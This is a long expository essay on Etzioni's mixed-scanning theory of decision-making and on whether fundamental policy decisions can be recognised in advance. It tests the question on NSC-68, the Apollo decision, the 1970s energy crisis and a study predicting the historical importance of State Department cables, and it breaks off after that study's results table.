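# Whether fundamental and incremental decisions can be told apart in advance

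## Fundamental and incremental decisions in Etzioni's mixed scanning

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed mixed scanning, a method of decision-making, in *Public Administration Review* in 1967. A government department or other large organisation faces more decisions than it can study thoroughly, so it has to examine some closely and others only lightly. Etzioni therefore separated "fundamental" decisions, which set the direction for what comes later, from "incremental" decisions, which lead up to fundamental ones or carry them out. A fundamental decision gets a broad review of the main options, while an incremental decision can be made by slightly adjusting existing practice.

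Etzioni called mixed scanning a "third" approach in the title of his article because there were already two others, and it borrows from both. One called for officials to examine everything before choosing, and the other for them to make small changes and observe the results.

### Examining everything, or changing a little at a time

The rational-comprehensive model is the more familiar of the two. The textbook chapter *Policy Adoption* lists its usual elements. A decision-maker isolates a problem, or at least finds a way to weigh it against other problems, and ranks the relevant goals. She examines the alternatives, works out the costs and benefits of each, compares them all, and chooses the one that achieves the most of her goals.

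This model sounds sensible but is hard to follow in practice. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Charles Lindblom (1959) described what it would require of an official responsible for policy on inflation. The official would first list every related value in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash. He would also need to know how much of each value is worth how much of every other, which would take an enormous inquiry into what members of society want. Then he would outline every possible policy, including strict central control with no prices or markets and a free market with no public controls, relying on whatever economic theory is available about these hypothetical economies. He would choose a policy only after comparing them all.

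Lindblom, a Yale scholar of economics and political science, thought no one could do this, and he took the United States federal budget as his case in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961). The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the printed committee hearings to many thousands more. No person or committee could know it well enough to make the thousands of comparisons that a real overview requires. Congress divides the work among subcommittees, but in Lindblom's view this only raises the limit without removing it. Somebody still has to coordinate the parts, some parts are too interdependent to separate, and the sensible way to divide the work changes with conditions.

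A second difficulty was that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its ends. One legislator may want lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them as a means to full employment. Both can vote for the same tax cut, but they may never vote for anything if they must first agree on which goal it serves.

Lindblom's alternative is known as incrementalism, though he called it "successive limited comparisons". An official who follows it might, for example, take steady prices as his main objective, consider a few other goals such as full employment, and disregard most other social values for now. He then compares a handful of policies close to the one already in force. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of Lindblom's 1959 article, includes his list of what this method leaves out: important possible outcomes, important alternative policies and important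 values. These omissions are deliberate. The official expects to return to the problem, and by comparing similar policies in succession he avoids needing most of the theory required to predict the effects of a very different one. A policy counts as good if the various analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about its purpose.

Most government decisions are incremental. *Policy Adoption* gives the examples of a small percentage increase in an agency's budget and a modest tightening of the eligibility rules for student loans. An official worried about the cost of student loans will seldom ask whether the state should lend to students at all. She compares two or three slightly stricter rules and picks one that her colleagues will accept. Any mistake she makes is probably small, and she revises the rule when the figures come in.

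The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, in *Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing*, judges that the evidence behind Lindblom's attack on the comprehensive model has grown stronger since 1959, both on the mental limits of individuals and on the way conflicting preferences shape policy. He finds the case for Lindblom's remedy, incrementalism as a strategy, more mixed. Etzioni had taken roughly that position in 1967, when he accepted that nobody can examine everything but denied that small steps were the only alternative.

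### Etzioni's complaint against small steps

Small steps can add up to a large change. According to *Policy Adoption*, many incremental decisions have made Social Security, the American public pension system, vastly different from the programme Congress authorised in 1935. Etzioni worried that nothing in incrementalism guides how the steps add up. They may bring a government back to where it began, or go in several directions at once and produce no overall progress. An official who compares each step only with the previous one has no way to notice either problem.

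Others have read Lindblom's method the same way. *Helping Health Care Providers and Clinical Scientists Understand Apparently Irrational Policy Decisions*, a primer on Canadian health policy, describes it as a sequence of disconnected steps that need not have any overall direction. Lindblom himself made a similar observation in his study of the budget, where he noted that some major tax and spending policies come about as accidents or by-products of other decisions, and that a "decision" to run a deficit is often just an outcome. He described this as a fact about budgets without calling it a fault. He thought the economists who did call it a fault were judging Congress against a textbook picture of rational choice without showing that the practice did any harm.

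Etzioni also objected that incremental decisions, because they come out of bargaining, tend to reflect the interests of those who are already powerful and organised, and to neglect people who are poor or unorganised. His other objection was that some decisions, such as declaring war, cannot be made in small steps. These decisions are few, but each sets the context for many smaller ones, so a theory that covers only the smaller ones leaves out what they depend on.

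Etzioni made the last point again in 1974, during the energy crisis that followed the Arab oil embargo. In an editorial for *Science*, "On Incrementing a Hurricane", he granted that small steps might be "the genius of democracy under most circumstances" but wrote that "to try to muddle through a hurricane is folly". Estimates of the cost of Project Independence, President Nixon's plan to free the country from imported oil, ran as high as $700 billion. Etzioni wanted more planning and national coordination than Americans usually welcome in peacetime, and he wanted the government to tell them the crisis was not temporary. He was judging the problem too big for small steps while the crisis was still going on.

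### Two cameras

Etzioni's 1967 article explains his method with the example of a worldwide weather watch by satellite. *Policy Adoption* reprints the passage. Under the comprehensive approach, cameras capable of fine detail would cover the entire sky as often as possible. They would produce a huge amount of detail that would be costly to analyse and likely to exceed the operators' ability to act on it, for instance by seeding clouds that could grow into hurricanes. An incrementalist would point the cameras at places where similar weather had developed in the recent past, and perhaps at a few nearby regions, but would miss any formation that arose somewhere unexpected.

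Mixed scanning works like a pair of cameras. A wide-angle camera covers the whole sky in little detail, and a second camera zooms in only on the areas that the wide-angle pictures suggest need a closer look.

Etzioni admitted that mixed scanning might miss trouble that only a detailed camera would reveal, since no detailed camera will be pointed at a patch of sky that looked calm from a distance. He claimed only that it is less likely than incrementalism to overlook obvious trouble in unfamiliar places. Catching trouble that is hard to see would require using the detailed camera everywhere, which would produce an overwhelming amount of detail.

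In an office, mixed scanning works roughly as follows. The decision-maker surveys the whole field, including options far from present policy, but leaves out the details so that she can finish. She then studies closely whatever seems to need more attention and chooses a direction. She proceeds by small steps, and from time to time she repeats the broad survey to check whether they still follow that direction.

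*Policy Adoption* cites the public administration scholars David Rosenbloom and Robert Kravchuk, who think the American government already uses mixed scanning occasionally. The Council of Economic Advisers watches the whole national economy and alerts the president to particular failures or threats of failure. Agencies that grow by small yearly increments also project their budgets five or ten years ahead, which can show them that they have been drifting. The projections address Etzioni's main complaint more directly than the Council does, because they let officials see where the increments are heading.

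Etzioni gave no fixed ratio for dividing effort between the broad look and the close one. In *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations*, an encyclopedia entry written almost fifty years after the article, Etzioni (2016) explains that "scanning" covers searching for information, collecting, processing and evaluating it, and drawing conclusions from it. The method includes rules for dividing resources among the levels of decision-making, and the proportions should change with the situation and also depend on who is deciding. A government with the power to carry out its decisions can use more scanning than a weak one, which would end up surveying options it lacks the means to pursue.

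### What makes a decision fundamental

In the satellite example, Etzioni sorts regions of the sky. For policy, he needed to sort decisions, and his 1967 definition does so by each decision's role among the others. Fundamental processes, as quoted in *Policy Adoption*, "set basic directions", while incremental processes "prepare for fundamental decisions and work them out after they have been reached".

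A decision-maker should also approach the two kinds of decision differently. For a fundamental decision, she explores the main alternatives in light of her goals but, unlike in the comprehensive model, leaves out specifics. For an incremental decision, she works much as Lindblom recommended, within the context set by the fundamental one. The definition therefore both describes what each kind of decision does and advises how thoroughly to examine the alternatives. She can follow that advice only if she can tell which kind of decision she is facing.

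Etzioni's distinction depends on whether a decision sets the direction for later ones, and his definition contains no measure of distance from existing policy, cost or subject matter. In ordinary use, and in much of the writing on incrementalism, an incremental decision is one that departs only slightly from existing policy, which anyone who knows that policy can check. Under Etzioni's definition, a very large sum may be incremental if it pays for the tenth year of a programme whose direction nobody is reconsidering, and a small grant may be fundamental if it commits a government to a new line of policy that later budgets will follow. The two measures will often agree. A declaration of war, for example, departs far from existing policy and also sets the context for thousands of later choices about conscription, taxes and supply. Where they disagree, mixed scanning needs Etzioni's measure,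 because a steep rise in spending on a settled programme may raise no question of direction.

Incremental decisions also matter in Etzioni's account, because some of them prepare for a later fundamental decision. A decision-maker who dismisses them as routine may find that they have narrowed her options by the time she takes a broad look.

Etzioni kept to this scheme. He expanded his critique of incrementalism in *The Active Society* (1968), a general theory of how societies guide themselves, and returned to the method in a 1986 article, "Mixed Scanning Revisited". He sometimes called an incremental decision a "bit decision". The 2016 entry still defines mixed scanning in nearly the same words as in 1967, as a combination of fundamental decisions and the incremental ones that prepare for them or work them out. It puts more emphasis on rank, calling the method "hierarchical", with fundamental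 decisions on the higher level.

### Where to spend scarce analysis

Suppose a department has forty matters to settle this year and enough analysts to study three of them properly. The comprehensive model would have it study all forty, which it cannot do. Incrementalism would let it settle all forty with little analysis, at the risk that one of them was the equivalent of a declaration of war. Mixed scanning is an attempt to choose which three to study. Labeling a decision "fundamental" here means that the department should spend money and analysts' time on it, and that the analysts should consider options nobody has proposed yet.

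Without such a rule, attention can drift towards detail. Lindblom noticed that members of the congressional appropriations subcommittees could use the budget either to plan broad policy or to control administrative detail, and that they leaned towards the detail, which left less attention for policy. Mixed scanning is meant to correct that drift, but how well it does so depends on how accurately people label decisions, and they can make two kinds of error. In a missed case, the department treats a fundamental decision as incremental and sets a direction for years without having looked at the alternatives. In a false alarm, it treats an incremental decision as fundamental and uses one of its three thorough studies on a matter that a small adjustment would have settled. A department too afraid of missed cases would label everything fundamental, and would again need forty studies with only enough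 analysts for three.

The department therefore has to label each of the forty matters fundamental or incremental before it assigns its analysts, when nobody has yet studied any of them in depth and none has had any consequences. Etzioni's critics doubt that a decision-maker can recognise a fundamental decision early enough for the label to guide where the analysis goes.

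## The charge of circularity and hindsight, tested on Etzioni's own examples

Textbooks that teach mixed scanning often add that Etzioni never explained how to recognise a fundamental decision. Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn, in *Policy Analysis for the Real World* (1984), observe that he has criteria for which weather formations deserve a closer look but none for which policy issues do. Christopher Ham and Michael Hill, in *The Policy Process in the Modern Capitalist State* (1984), also want criteria, and they doubt that fundamental decisions matter as much as he thinks. The Department of Public Health & Policy's student reader, *Health Policy* (1992), reprints the relevant chapters of both books. Kent Buse, Nicholas Mays and Gill Walt are gentler in *Power and the policy process*, a chapter of their textbook *Making Health Policy* (2005). They report that many analysts find mixed scanning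 a fairly accurate account of how governments decide, but they call the distinction between major and minor decisions "conceptually murky".

At least five different objections lie behind remarks like these, and an answer to one can leave the others standing.

### A circle in the definitions

Etzioni defines each kind of decision by its relation to the other. Suppose an official has to classify the purchase of a radar. The purchase is incremental if it works out the details of some fundamental decision, such as building an air defence. But the decision to build an air defence counts as fundamental only if purchases like this one work out its details. The official can't apply either label without first having applied the other. This argument is a reconstruction of what Hogwood and Gunn, and Ham and Hill, could mean when they complain of missing criteria. They don't make it themselves.

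Many useful words are defined in terms of each other. A parent is someone who has a child and a child is someone who has a parent, yet a registrar can tell them apart because she can check who gave birth to whom without using either word. Etzioni's terms, "fundamental" and "incremental", are similar because some choices make sense only if somebody has already made another. Nobody chooses a landing site on the Moon, for example, unless somebody has decided to go there. An official who can see which choices depend on which can tell the two kinds of decision apart without relying on the circular definition, so the circularity does no harm by itself.

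She can see this easily for old decisions, because the choices that depended on them are in the files. For a decision she is about to make, most of the choices that will depend on it have not been made yet, so a tidier definition would not remove her difficulty.

Some of the confusion also comes from paraphrase. *Power and the policy process* uses "major" and "minor" decisions in the text, and "fundamental" and "routine" decisions in a table. Neither pair means quite what Etzioni meant. A routine decision may matter a great deal to the people it affects without changing the direction of policy.

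### The regress charge

The regress charge is about cost. It runs as follows:

1. An official should examine a decision broadly only if it is fundamental.
2. It is fundamental only if it will set the direction for later decisions.
3. She can find out whether it will do that only by examining it broadly.
4. So she has to examine every decision broadly to learn which ones need it, and mixed scanning saves her nothing.

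This too is a reconstruction. Hogwood and Gunn come closest to it when they criticize Etzioni's satellite analogy. The earth's surface has a fixed shape, so a camera can cover it in a simple pattern, and meteorologists know fairly well what they are looking for. It is much less clear how the social world is laid out or which of its features deserve attention.

The third premise is the weak one. A triage nurse in an emergency department takes a pulse and a temperature, asks a few questions and decides who sees a doctor first. She does this without diagnosing anyone, and it takes far less effort than the examination that follows. Etzioni's broad survey works the same way. It can be shallow as long as some easily checked signs usually accompany what the official is looking for. Such a screen will produce some errors but may still be worthwhile, as with environmental review in the United States.

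Only Hogwood and Gunn's narrower complaint holds up, which is that Etzioni did not tell officials how to spot a fundamental decision in a list of forty policy matters. The nurse, by contrast, knows that a racing pulse is a bad sign, and a forecaster knows what a young hurricane looks like from above.

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror had already named this step "metapolicymaking", or deciding how to decide, and in the 1960s he put it at the head of a scheme of eighteen phases for making policy. His idea helps against the regress because a department can design a procedure once and then apply it to hundreds of decisions.

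Dror also named three situations in which small steps are not enough. Existing policy may be so bad that adjusting it is pointless. The problem may be changing so quickly that past experience misleads. Or new means may have appeared that people will overlook if they only adjust what they have, as when armies make small improvements to their weapons each year and end up equipped for the previous war. An official can check for all three situations before making a decision.

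The conditions for incrementalism describe the state of a whole field, however, and even in a fast-changing field most decisions are small. People also disagree about whether the conditions apply. Lindblom answered in 1964 that they held in the United States, and even in a fairly stable dictatorship such as the Soviet Union. Ham and Hill, drawing on a 1980 article by Gilbert Smith and David May, add that Dror tells officials to make a preliminary estimate of the pay-offs without giving the criteria for it. If that estimate has to be a good one, officials must do the full analysis first.

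### The hindsight charge

Someone could accept everything in the nurse's favour and still object that she examines a patient who is already ill. The official is looking for effects that have not happened. Spelled out, the hindsight charge is:

1. A decision is fundamental if later decisions in fact follow the direction it sets.
2. Whether they follow it depends on later events, such as elections, wars and inventions.
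3. Nobody knows those events when the decision is made.
4. So nobody can know at that time that the decision is fundamental.

Again, none of Etzioni's critics among these textbook writers makes this charge in full. Management research gives it some support. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, point out that researchers usually start from something an organisation did, such as buying a computer or another firm. They assume that somebody must have decided on it, search backwards for the moment of decision, and generally find one. Langley and colleagues suspect that this result owes a good deal to the method. A history of great decisions written this way will make them look more distinct than they looked to the people involved at the time.

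The argument is valid if "know" means know for certain, but the department choosing three of its forty matters to study does not need certainty. An insurer cannot say which houses will burn down this year, but it still charges more to insure those with thatched roofs. The department needs forecasts that beat picking three matters at random by enough to justify the effort of making them. How accurate such forecasts are is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it on State Department cables.

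The first premise is also open to doubt, because "sets a direction" has two readings. It could mean that later decisions actually follow, which supports the hindsight charge. Or it could mean that the people deciding intend them to follow, which anyone can check on the day by reading the document. The second reading counts too many decisions as fundamental, because governments announce new directions all the time. Etzioni gave an example in his editorial for Science (1974), where he called Project Independence, with its twenty-year goal, "little more than a slogan". The project was fundamental by intention, but it had not yet directed anything. Nobody had decided which sources of energy to concentrate on, how to develop them or whether independence was worth the price.

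On a more usable reading, between these two, an official judges a decision by what it commits people to. A signed contract, a statute or a half-built reactor already exists when she makes her judgement, and it makes some later choices easier and others harder. Events may still overturn the commitment, but she can inspect it without predicting the next election.

Hogwood and Gunn note, in their chapter on how governments find out about problems, that comprehensive planning is easiest when information is plentiful and little is changing, which is when a government needs it least. A department can notice a faint signal now and study it once more is known, but by then it may be too late to begin preparing. Waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that a missed case does damage before the evidence arrives.

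### A matter of degree, and of where one sits

Smith and May, quoted by Ham and Hill, object that "fundamental decisions in one context are incremental in another and vice versa". A new hospital may be a town's largest decision in a generation but only one item in the health ministry's building programme. Langley and colleagues describe the same thing within a single firm. When a company announces a new factory, some managers may see a minor decision about where to put it, while others see a major commitment to expand in the market.

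Lindblom added the point about degree in 1979 in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", his reply to twenty years of critics. He argued that policy steps lie on a continuum from small to large. Raising or lowering the central bank's discount rate is a very small step. The original decision to use the discount rate as a policy tool was somewhat larger. Creating the Federal Reserve was larger still, but he counted it as incremental, unlike abolishing money. Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky made a similar point in the title of an article published that year, "On Change: or, There is no Magic Size for an Increment".

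If fundamental and incremental decisions differ only in degree, any line between them is arbitrary. If the same decision also falls on different sides of that line for different people, the label is not a property of the decision itself. Together, these points imply that there is no answer when an official asks whether the decision in front of her is fundamental.

Both premises are hard to deny, but they prove less than they seem to. The department in the example can carry out only three studies, so it needs a ranking rather than a dividing line, and the cutoff depends on how many decisions its analysts can study. The official can settle the question of level by saying whose later choices she means. Hogwood and Gunn do this with money. An agency head might order a study of every proposal that costs more than £100,000, but that sum is significant for a small agency and almost nothing for a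 large one, so they prefer a threshold of, say, 2 per cent of the agency's budgeted revenue spending.

Lindblom's banking example also shows that a small decision can be fundamental. He placed the first use of the discount rate near the small end of his scale, but by Etzioni's definition it was fundamental for every later change in the rate, since none of them would have made sense without it. Arranging decisions on a continuum of size therefore does little to weaken Etzioni's distinction, though role is also a matter of degree, because some decisions have many more later decisions depending on them than others.

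In the same article Lindblom separated incremental politics, which is change by small steps, from incremental analysis, which is a way of studying options. He now recommended strategic analysis, meaning any carefully chosen set of shortcuts for simplifying a complex problem, and was willing to add speculative and even utopian thinking about distant futures. This resembles Etzioni's wide-angle camera. If analysts can vary how thorough they are by degrees, a department has less need to sort decisions into fundamental and incremental ones. Jonathan Bendor, in *Incrementalism*, finds that practice has moved in much the same direction. Hardly anyone now follows Lindblom's original strategy as a whole, but his individual rules of thumb are widely used in many fields, often alongside the optimising methods he had contrasted them with.

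Ham and Hill accept that the boundary is a real problem, but they think a fundamental decision is not hard to identify in many cases. They give four examples: whether to build nuclear reactors for energy, whether to explore space, whether to develop supersonic airliners, and whether to rely on nuclear weapons. In support they cite David Braybrooke and Lindblom, who wrote in 1963 that the members of any society tend to agree on which changes are important.

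This convergence is useful evidence, and it may be all an official needs for large and visible cases. It is much less useful for matters that nobody discusses, because a society may agree that a question is unimportant when hardly any of its members have considered it. Lindblom later conceded that what he called grand issues, such as private enterprise and the distribution of wealth, seldom reach the agenda because opinion about them is so uniform.

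### Directions that nobody decided on

Ham and Hill raise a separate objection, doubting whether fundamental decisions matter so much. In many organisations, they write, people justify what they do by saying that things have always been done this way, and cannot point to any fundamental decision behind it. Unplanned drift may be more common than Etzioni assumes. *Power and the policy process* gives an example from the control of congenital syphilis. On Etzioni's model, a health ministry would periodically estimate the burden of each major disease and set broad spending targets, and programme managers would then compare particular treatments in detail. Some countries do this, but in many poorer ones policy drifts, follows political pressure, or goes where international funds are available.

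The most thorough version comes from Langley and colleagues, who define a decision as a commitment to act and argue that organisations often act without one. They repeat a story that had circulated in Europe some years earlier, about a large car firm whose top managers hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to introduce a major new model. Someone may have made that decision, but the car may also have come about because one person made a speculative design in clay, another saw what it would mean for the engineers, and thousands of small choices about bumpers and assembly lines followed. They also quote an executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors."

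Mixed scanning allocates scrutiny among decisions, but some of the most important directions come about without any identifiable decision. A procedure for sorting decisions will miss these directions, however good its criteria are.

Etzioni's periodic broad survey partly answers the drift objection. A survey that a department holds every three years doesn't need a decision to trigger it, and it might have caught the car while it was still a clay model. But this answer relies on a schedule and abandons the attempt to sort these cases into fundamental and incremental. Drift is the only one of the five objections that better sorting could not meet.

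### Signs that an official can check beforehand

Most of the replies so far depend on having signs that are easy to check, and Hogwood and Gunn tried to supply them. The stage of their method that they regard as crucial is issue filtration, or, in Dror's phrase, "deciding how to decide". They expect most issues to be handled through ordinary bargaining and small adjustments, and probably only a small minority to need a planned analysis. To find that minority, they ask about twenty questions about an issue's context, its internal character, its repercussions, and the costs of acting on it and of studying it. Five signs matter most for Etzioni's distinction, and each has a counterpart among their questions.

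| Sign | Question in the 1984 checklist | What an official could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Size of departure | "What scale of consequences is involved?" | Whether the choice opens a new area of activity, closes one or replaces a whole programme |
| Dependence of later choices | "Is the issue likely to ramify and affect other issues?" | Which plans and budgets have to wait for the answer |
| Cost of reversal | "Will acting upon the issue restrict the agency's future flexibility of action?" | Contracts, legal duties, and buildings or equipment with no other use |
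| Number affected | "Will many people be affected?" | How many people the rule or service covers |
| Indivisibility | "Cost increment or quantum jump?" | The price of the smallest version that would work |

The questions about dependence and reversal come closest to what Etzioni meant by setting a direction. The other questions address it only indirectly. A law requiring drivers to wear seat belts, Hogwood and Gunn's example of a large constituency, affects nearly everybody who travels in a car, but few later decisions depend on it. Hogwood and Gunn also warn against considering only the number of people affected, because a small group may have its life at stake. Size of departure is the easiest to check and the most likely to mislead, for the reason given in the discussion of Lindblom's discount rate.

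They quote the policy analyst Clive Wiseman on irreversibility. He wanted very detailed study of any option that would commit significant resources far into the future "in a virtually irreversible way". An official can estimate much of this beforehand. For example, she can ask what it would cost to cancel a contract in the third year, and a lawyer or an engineer may be able to tell her within a week.

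With the full list, Hogwood and Gunn are asking a slightly different question from Etzioni's. They want to know where analysis will be useful, so they also ask whether there is time for it and whether politicians have already made up their minds. They remark that only a brave analyst would have proposed studying alternatives to monetarism in Mrs Thatcher's Whitehall. They also give low priority to issues such as abortion and capital punishment, where people disagree about values more than facts. Monetarism set the direction for a great many later decisions, yet it would have ranked low on this checklist. A department that used all twenty questions to find its fundamental decisions would miss some of the most important because they were awkward to study.

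One of their questions, how central an issue is to the organisation, brings back the old problem. They say centrality is "difficult to define but easy to recognize in practice", and Etzioni could have said the same of fundamental decisions. Herbert Simon had a similar problem when he divided decisions into programmed ones, which are repetitive and have a definite procedure, and non-programmed ones, which are new or unstructured. Anyone can check whether a procedure exists, but Simon also counted as non-programmed any decision important enough to deserve individual treatment, and the official needs some other test to identify those.

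### American rearmament in 1950

The five signs can be tested on Etzioni's own examples. In the Science editorial he cited the Korean War as a moment when a democracy had stopped muddling. At the war's onset, he wrote, the United States realised that it had to double its defence budget within one year as a share of gross national product. He said France had learned the same lesson when it was invaded "in 1939" (the German invasion came in May 1940). Both examples are poor evidence that decisions can be sorted in advance, because anyone can see that the situation is serious once an invasion has begun. Sorting them by what officials could see beforehand is a harder test.

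The American case can be judged from NSC-68, a secret paper that State and Defense Department officials completed for President Truman in April 1950. NSC-68 argued for a rapid and very large build-up of American and allied strength against the Soviet Union. Truman did not approve it straight away and asked what the programmes would cost. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, and he approved the paper's conclusions in September.

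By most of the signs, the question in NSC-68 was plainly fundamental that April. The build-up was a sharp departure from the tight military budgets of the late 1940s. Later choices about taxes, conscription, bases and aid to allies would depend on it, and it would affect millions of people. It was less clear that the build-up would be hard to reverse, since the country had sent most of its forces home quickly after 1945. Indivisibility was missing, because a government can add one division or ten. NSC-68 treated the size of the military effort as a question of direction before the Korean War began, and to that extent the hindsight charge fails.

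The charge is stronger against NSC-68 itself. The paper led to no new spending in April. If North Korea had not invaded the South, Truman might have accepted a much smaller programme, and the paper might now be of only minor interest. It is also hard to say which event was the decision: the paper, the order to fight in Korea, the approval in September or the votes in Congress that funded the programme. An official could have classified the question in advance with some confidence, but could not have classified the document with the same confidence.

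The new level of spending outlasted the Korean War, so rearmament had set a direction by anybody's definition. More than five years after the armistice, *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's*, a study paper for the 1959–61 Congress, put national security at over half of all federal expenditure and just under 10 per cent of gross national product.

Recognising that a question is important does not guarantee that anyone examines it broadly, though. Samuel Huntington opened *Strategic Planning and the Political Process* (1960) by reporting complaints that statesmen and scholars had been making about American strategy for a decade or more. These critics said that Washington settled the overall size of the military effort case by case, with no general purpose to guide it, and that the real issues did not reach the highest level. If they were right, a government can label a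 decision correctly and then bargain over it like any other.

### The Moon in 1961

In his 1967 article, Etzioni named the start of the space programme, along with declarations of war, as a decision that incrementalists underrate. The clearest single choice in that programme came on 25 May 1961, when President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Kennedy himself supplied much of the basis for classing the decision as fundamental at the time. He called it a new course that would last for many years and carry very heavy costs, which he estimated at an extra seven to nine billion dollars over the next five years. He also said that it would be better not to go at all than to go halfway.

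That last remark anticipates Schulman's (1975) argument in *Nonincremental Policy Making*. Schulman objected that other political scientists treated all policy as marginal adjustment, in which a government hands out benefits piece by piece according to who has power or whose need has attracted attention. He argued that some policies are indivisible, and used manned space exploration as his case. A government that completes only half of a Moon programme lands nobody on the Moon, whereas one that halves its school meals budget still feeds some of the children.

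Hogwood and Gunn took up the idea from Schulman's later work. A city such as Bradford can try a small traffic scheme, and if it works, other towns can copy it with little formal analysis. A fusion reactor has a critical size below which it does not work, so even the first step is enormous. Hogwood and Gunn put space travel and the Concorde airliner in the same class as the reactor. They thought the case for extensive study beforehand was clearest when the minimum outlay was very large, especially if it was nearly irreversible.

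Indivisibility may be the best of the five signs for sorting decisions in advance, because it depends so little on later events. Engineers in 1961 could tell that no cheap version of Apollo existed, even though they could not say whether it would succeed. The Moon decision also scores highly on size of departure and dependence of later choices, because rockets, launch sites and contracts all had to wait for the goal. Once Congress had accepted the goal, NASA could work towards it in stages, which are a good example of what Etzioni meant by incremental decisions that work out a fundamental one.

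Indivisibility is an imperfect sign that a decision is fundamental. A single large bridge is indivisible, but it may leave a country's transport policy unchanged. Relying on indivisibility would also miss programmes that start small and grow, as Social Security did. Schulman showed that small steps are a bad method for some decisions, which are fairly easy to spot, but he did not show that all fundamental decisions are of this kind.

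Kennedy's Moon decision governed almost everything NASA did for about a decade, but it left open what should come next. Schulman cites a study of the government's attempts, between 1962 and 1968, to decide what manned programme should follow the landing. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972. Someone at NASA in 1961 would have been right to call the decision fundamental, though it would have been less of a guide for anyone planning the next fifty years of space travel.

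### The energy crisis, judged while it was happening

The 1974 editorial is the closest Etzioni came to setting himself a test. Writing a year after the energy crisis began, he complained that the country still had no national energy policy and that the ideas under discussion were "quite incremental in nature". His reasons for wanting more match the signs above fairly well. The cost might be gigantic, a series of choices about sources and methods still needed a direction, and he expected the American way of life to change significantly over the next decade whichever course the government took.

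He was right that the crisis was more than a passing shortage. Oil prices jumped again in 1979. In the mid-1990s, when Project Independence's twenty years were up, the country was importing more oil than it had in 1974. It did not export more energy than it imported until 2019, after drillers had learned to extract oil and gas from shale on a large scale.

His forecast of the consequences was worse. He wanted the government to warn Americans of "a not trivial reduction" in their standard of living, but ten years later they were consuming more per head than before. Evidently, someone can recognize that a decision is fundamental and still be wrong about its consequences, which gives some support to the idea that decisions can be sorted early.

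His remedy is harder to judge because nobody tried it. Congress set fuel-economy standards for cars and created an oil reserve in 1975, and later governments added measures one at a time. A master plan might have reduced imports sooner, but it might also have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the wrong energy sources, since planners in 1974 would probably not have chosen the kind of drilling that eventually closed the gap.

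## State Department cables and the prediction of historical importance

In May 1618 Protestant nobles threw two imperial governors and their secretary out of a window of Prague Castle, and the war that followed lasted until 1648. Nobody in Prague could have written in their diary that evening, "The Thirty Years' War began today." The philosopher Arthur Danto built an argument on this example in the 1960s. He was writing about historians rather than officials, but his argument is probably the best philosophical support for the charge that fundamental decisions can be identified only in hindsight.

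Danto, in *Narration and Knowledge*, calls "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" a narrative sentence because it describes one event by referring to a later one. He imagines an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down as it happens. The chronicler could record the nobles' plans and the governors' fright. But even complete knowledge of the present would not let him write the narrative sentence in 1618, because the war's length depended on events that had not yet happened.

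Danto thought that historians judge most actions in this way. Chiel van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), retells Danto's example of Frederick, the Elector Palatine, who tried to win and then regain the crown of Bohemia. Frederick knew what he wanted when he raised money and looked for allies, but historians care about his actions mainly because they affected the wider war in ways he neither intended nor could have foreseen.

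Like the hindsight charge, the argument rules out knowing at the time how important an event will become, but not guessing it. Van den Akker illustrates the distinction with Danto's own book, published in 1965. A reader that year might have had good grounds for predicting that it would become a classic, but they would differ from the grounds for saying in 1985 that it had become one.

Recent critics have tried to limit Danto's argument further. Veli Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that Danto confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. Starting a thirty-year war is a relation to later events, and so is being fundamental in Etzioni's sense. *What did Danto show?*, a paper of June 2026, separates two reasons why a perfect observer might miss an event's importance. The relevant facts may not be settled yet, as in Prague, or people may lack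 the concept they need. In 1831, for example, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley, and neither noticed the signs of glaciers around them. The paper concludes that all this has negligible practical importance, since everyone already knows that an explanation must wait if the facts are still open.

That may be fair to historians, who can wait, but an official deciding what to study this year needs to know how good the guesses are.

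### Two million cables

Joseph Risi, Amit Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, used American diplomatic cables to measure how well historical importance can be predicted. The State Department began storing its cables as electronic records in 1973, and the government had declassified them up to 1979. The collection held 1,952,029 messages between Washington and its embassies and consulates. Most dealt with routine matters such as travel schedules and embassy social functions, which was useful because a fair test needs many events that looked trivial at the time.

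The researchers then estimated how important each cable had seemed to the people who sent it, using the marks that the diplomats had put on their messages. The label "Cherokee", for instance, meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Other marks restricted who could read a cable, or identified it as administrative. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables closely, picked out 22 of these marks and gave each a positive or negative weight. A cable's score for importance at the time was the sum of the weights of its marks.

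A cable counted as historically important if it appeared in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official series of documents on American foreign policy. By law the series must give a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" account, and State Department historians compile it decades after the events. They had chosen 1,723 of the cables, or about one in 1,130.

The simplest model used only the diplomats' marks and predicted that historians would choose any cable that scored above some threshold. A second model was meant to come closer to Danto's chronicler. It combined many small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about a cable, and used thousands of features, including subject tags and 500 topics that a separate program had extracted from the wording of the messages. The researchers trained it on the cables of 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices from those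 years, then tested it on the cables of 1979.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The historians chose 168 of the 321,654 cables in the 1979 test. The two methods did as follows:

| | Diplomats' marks alone | Simulated chronicler |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked out | 770 | 200 |
| Correct | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Missed cases | 151 | 141 |

About 2 per cent of the picks based on the marks alone were right. With the simulated chronicler, 13.5 per cent were right, but the picks still missed 141 of the 168 cables that historians wanted.

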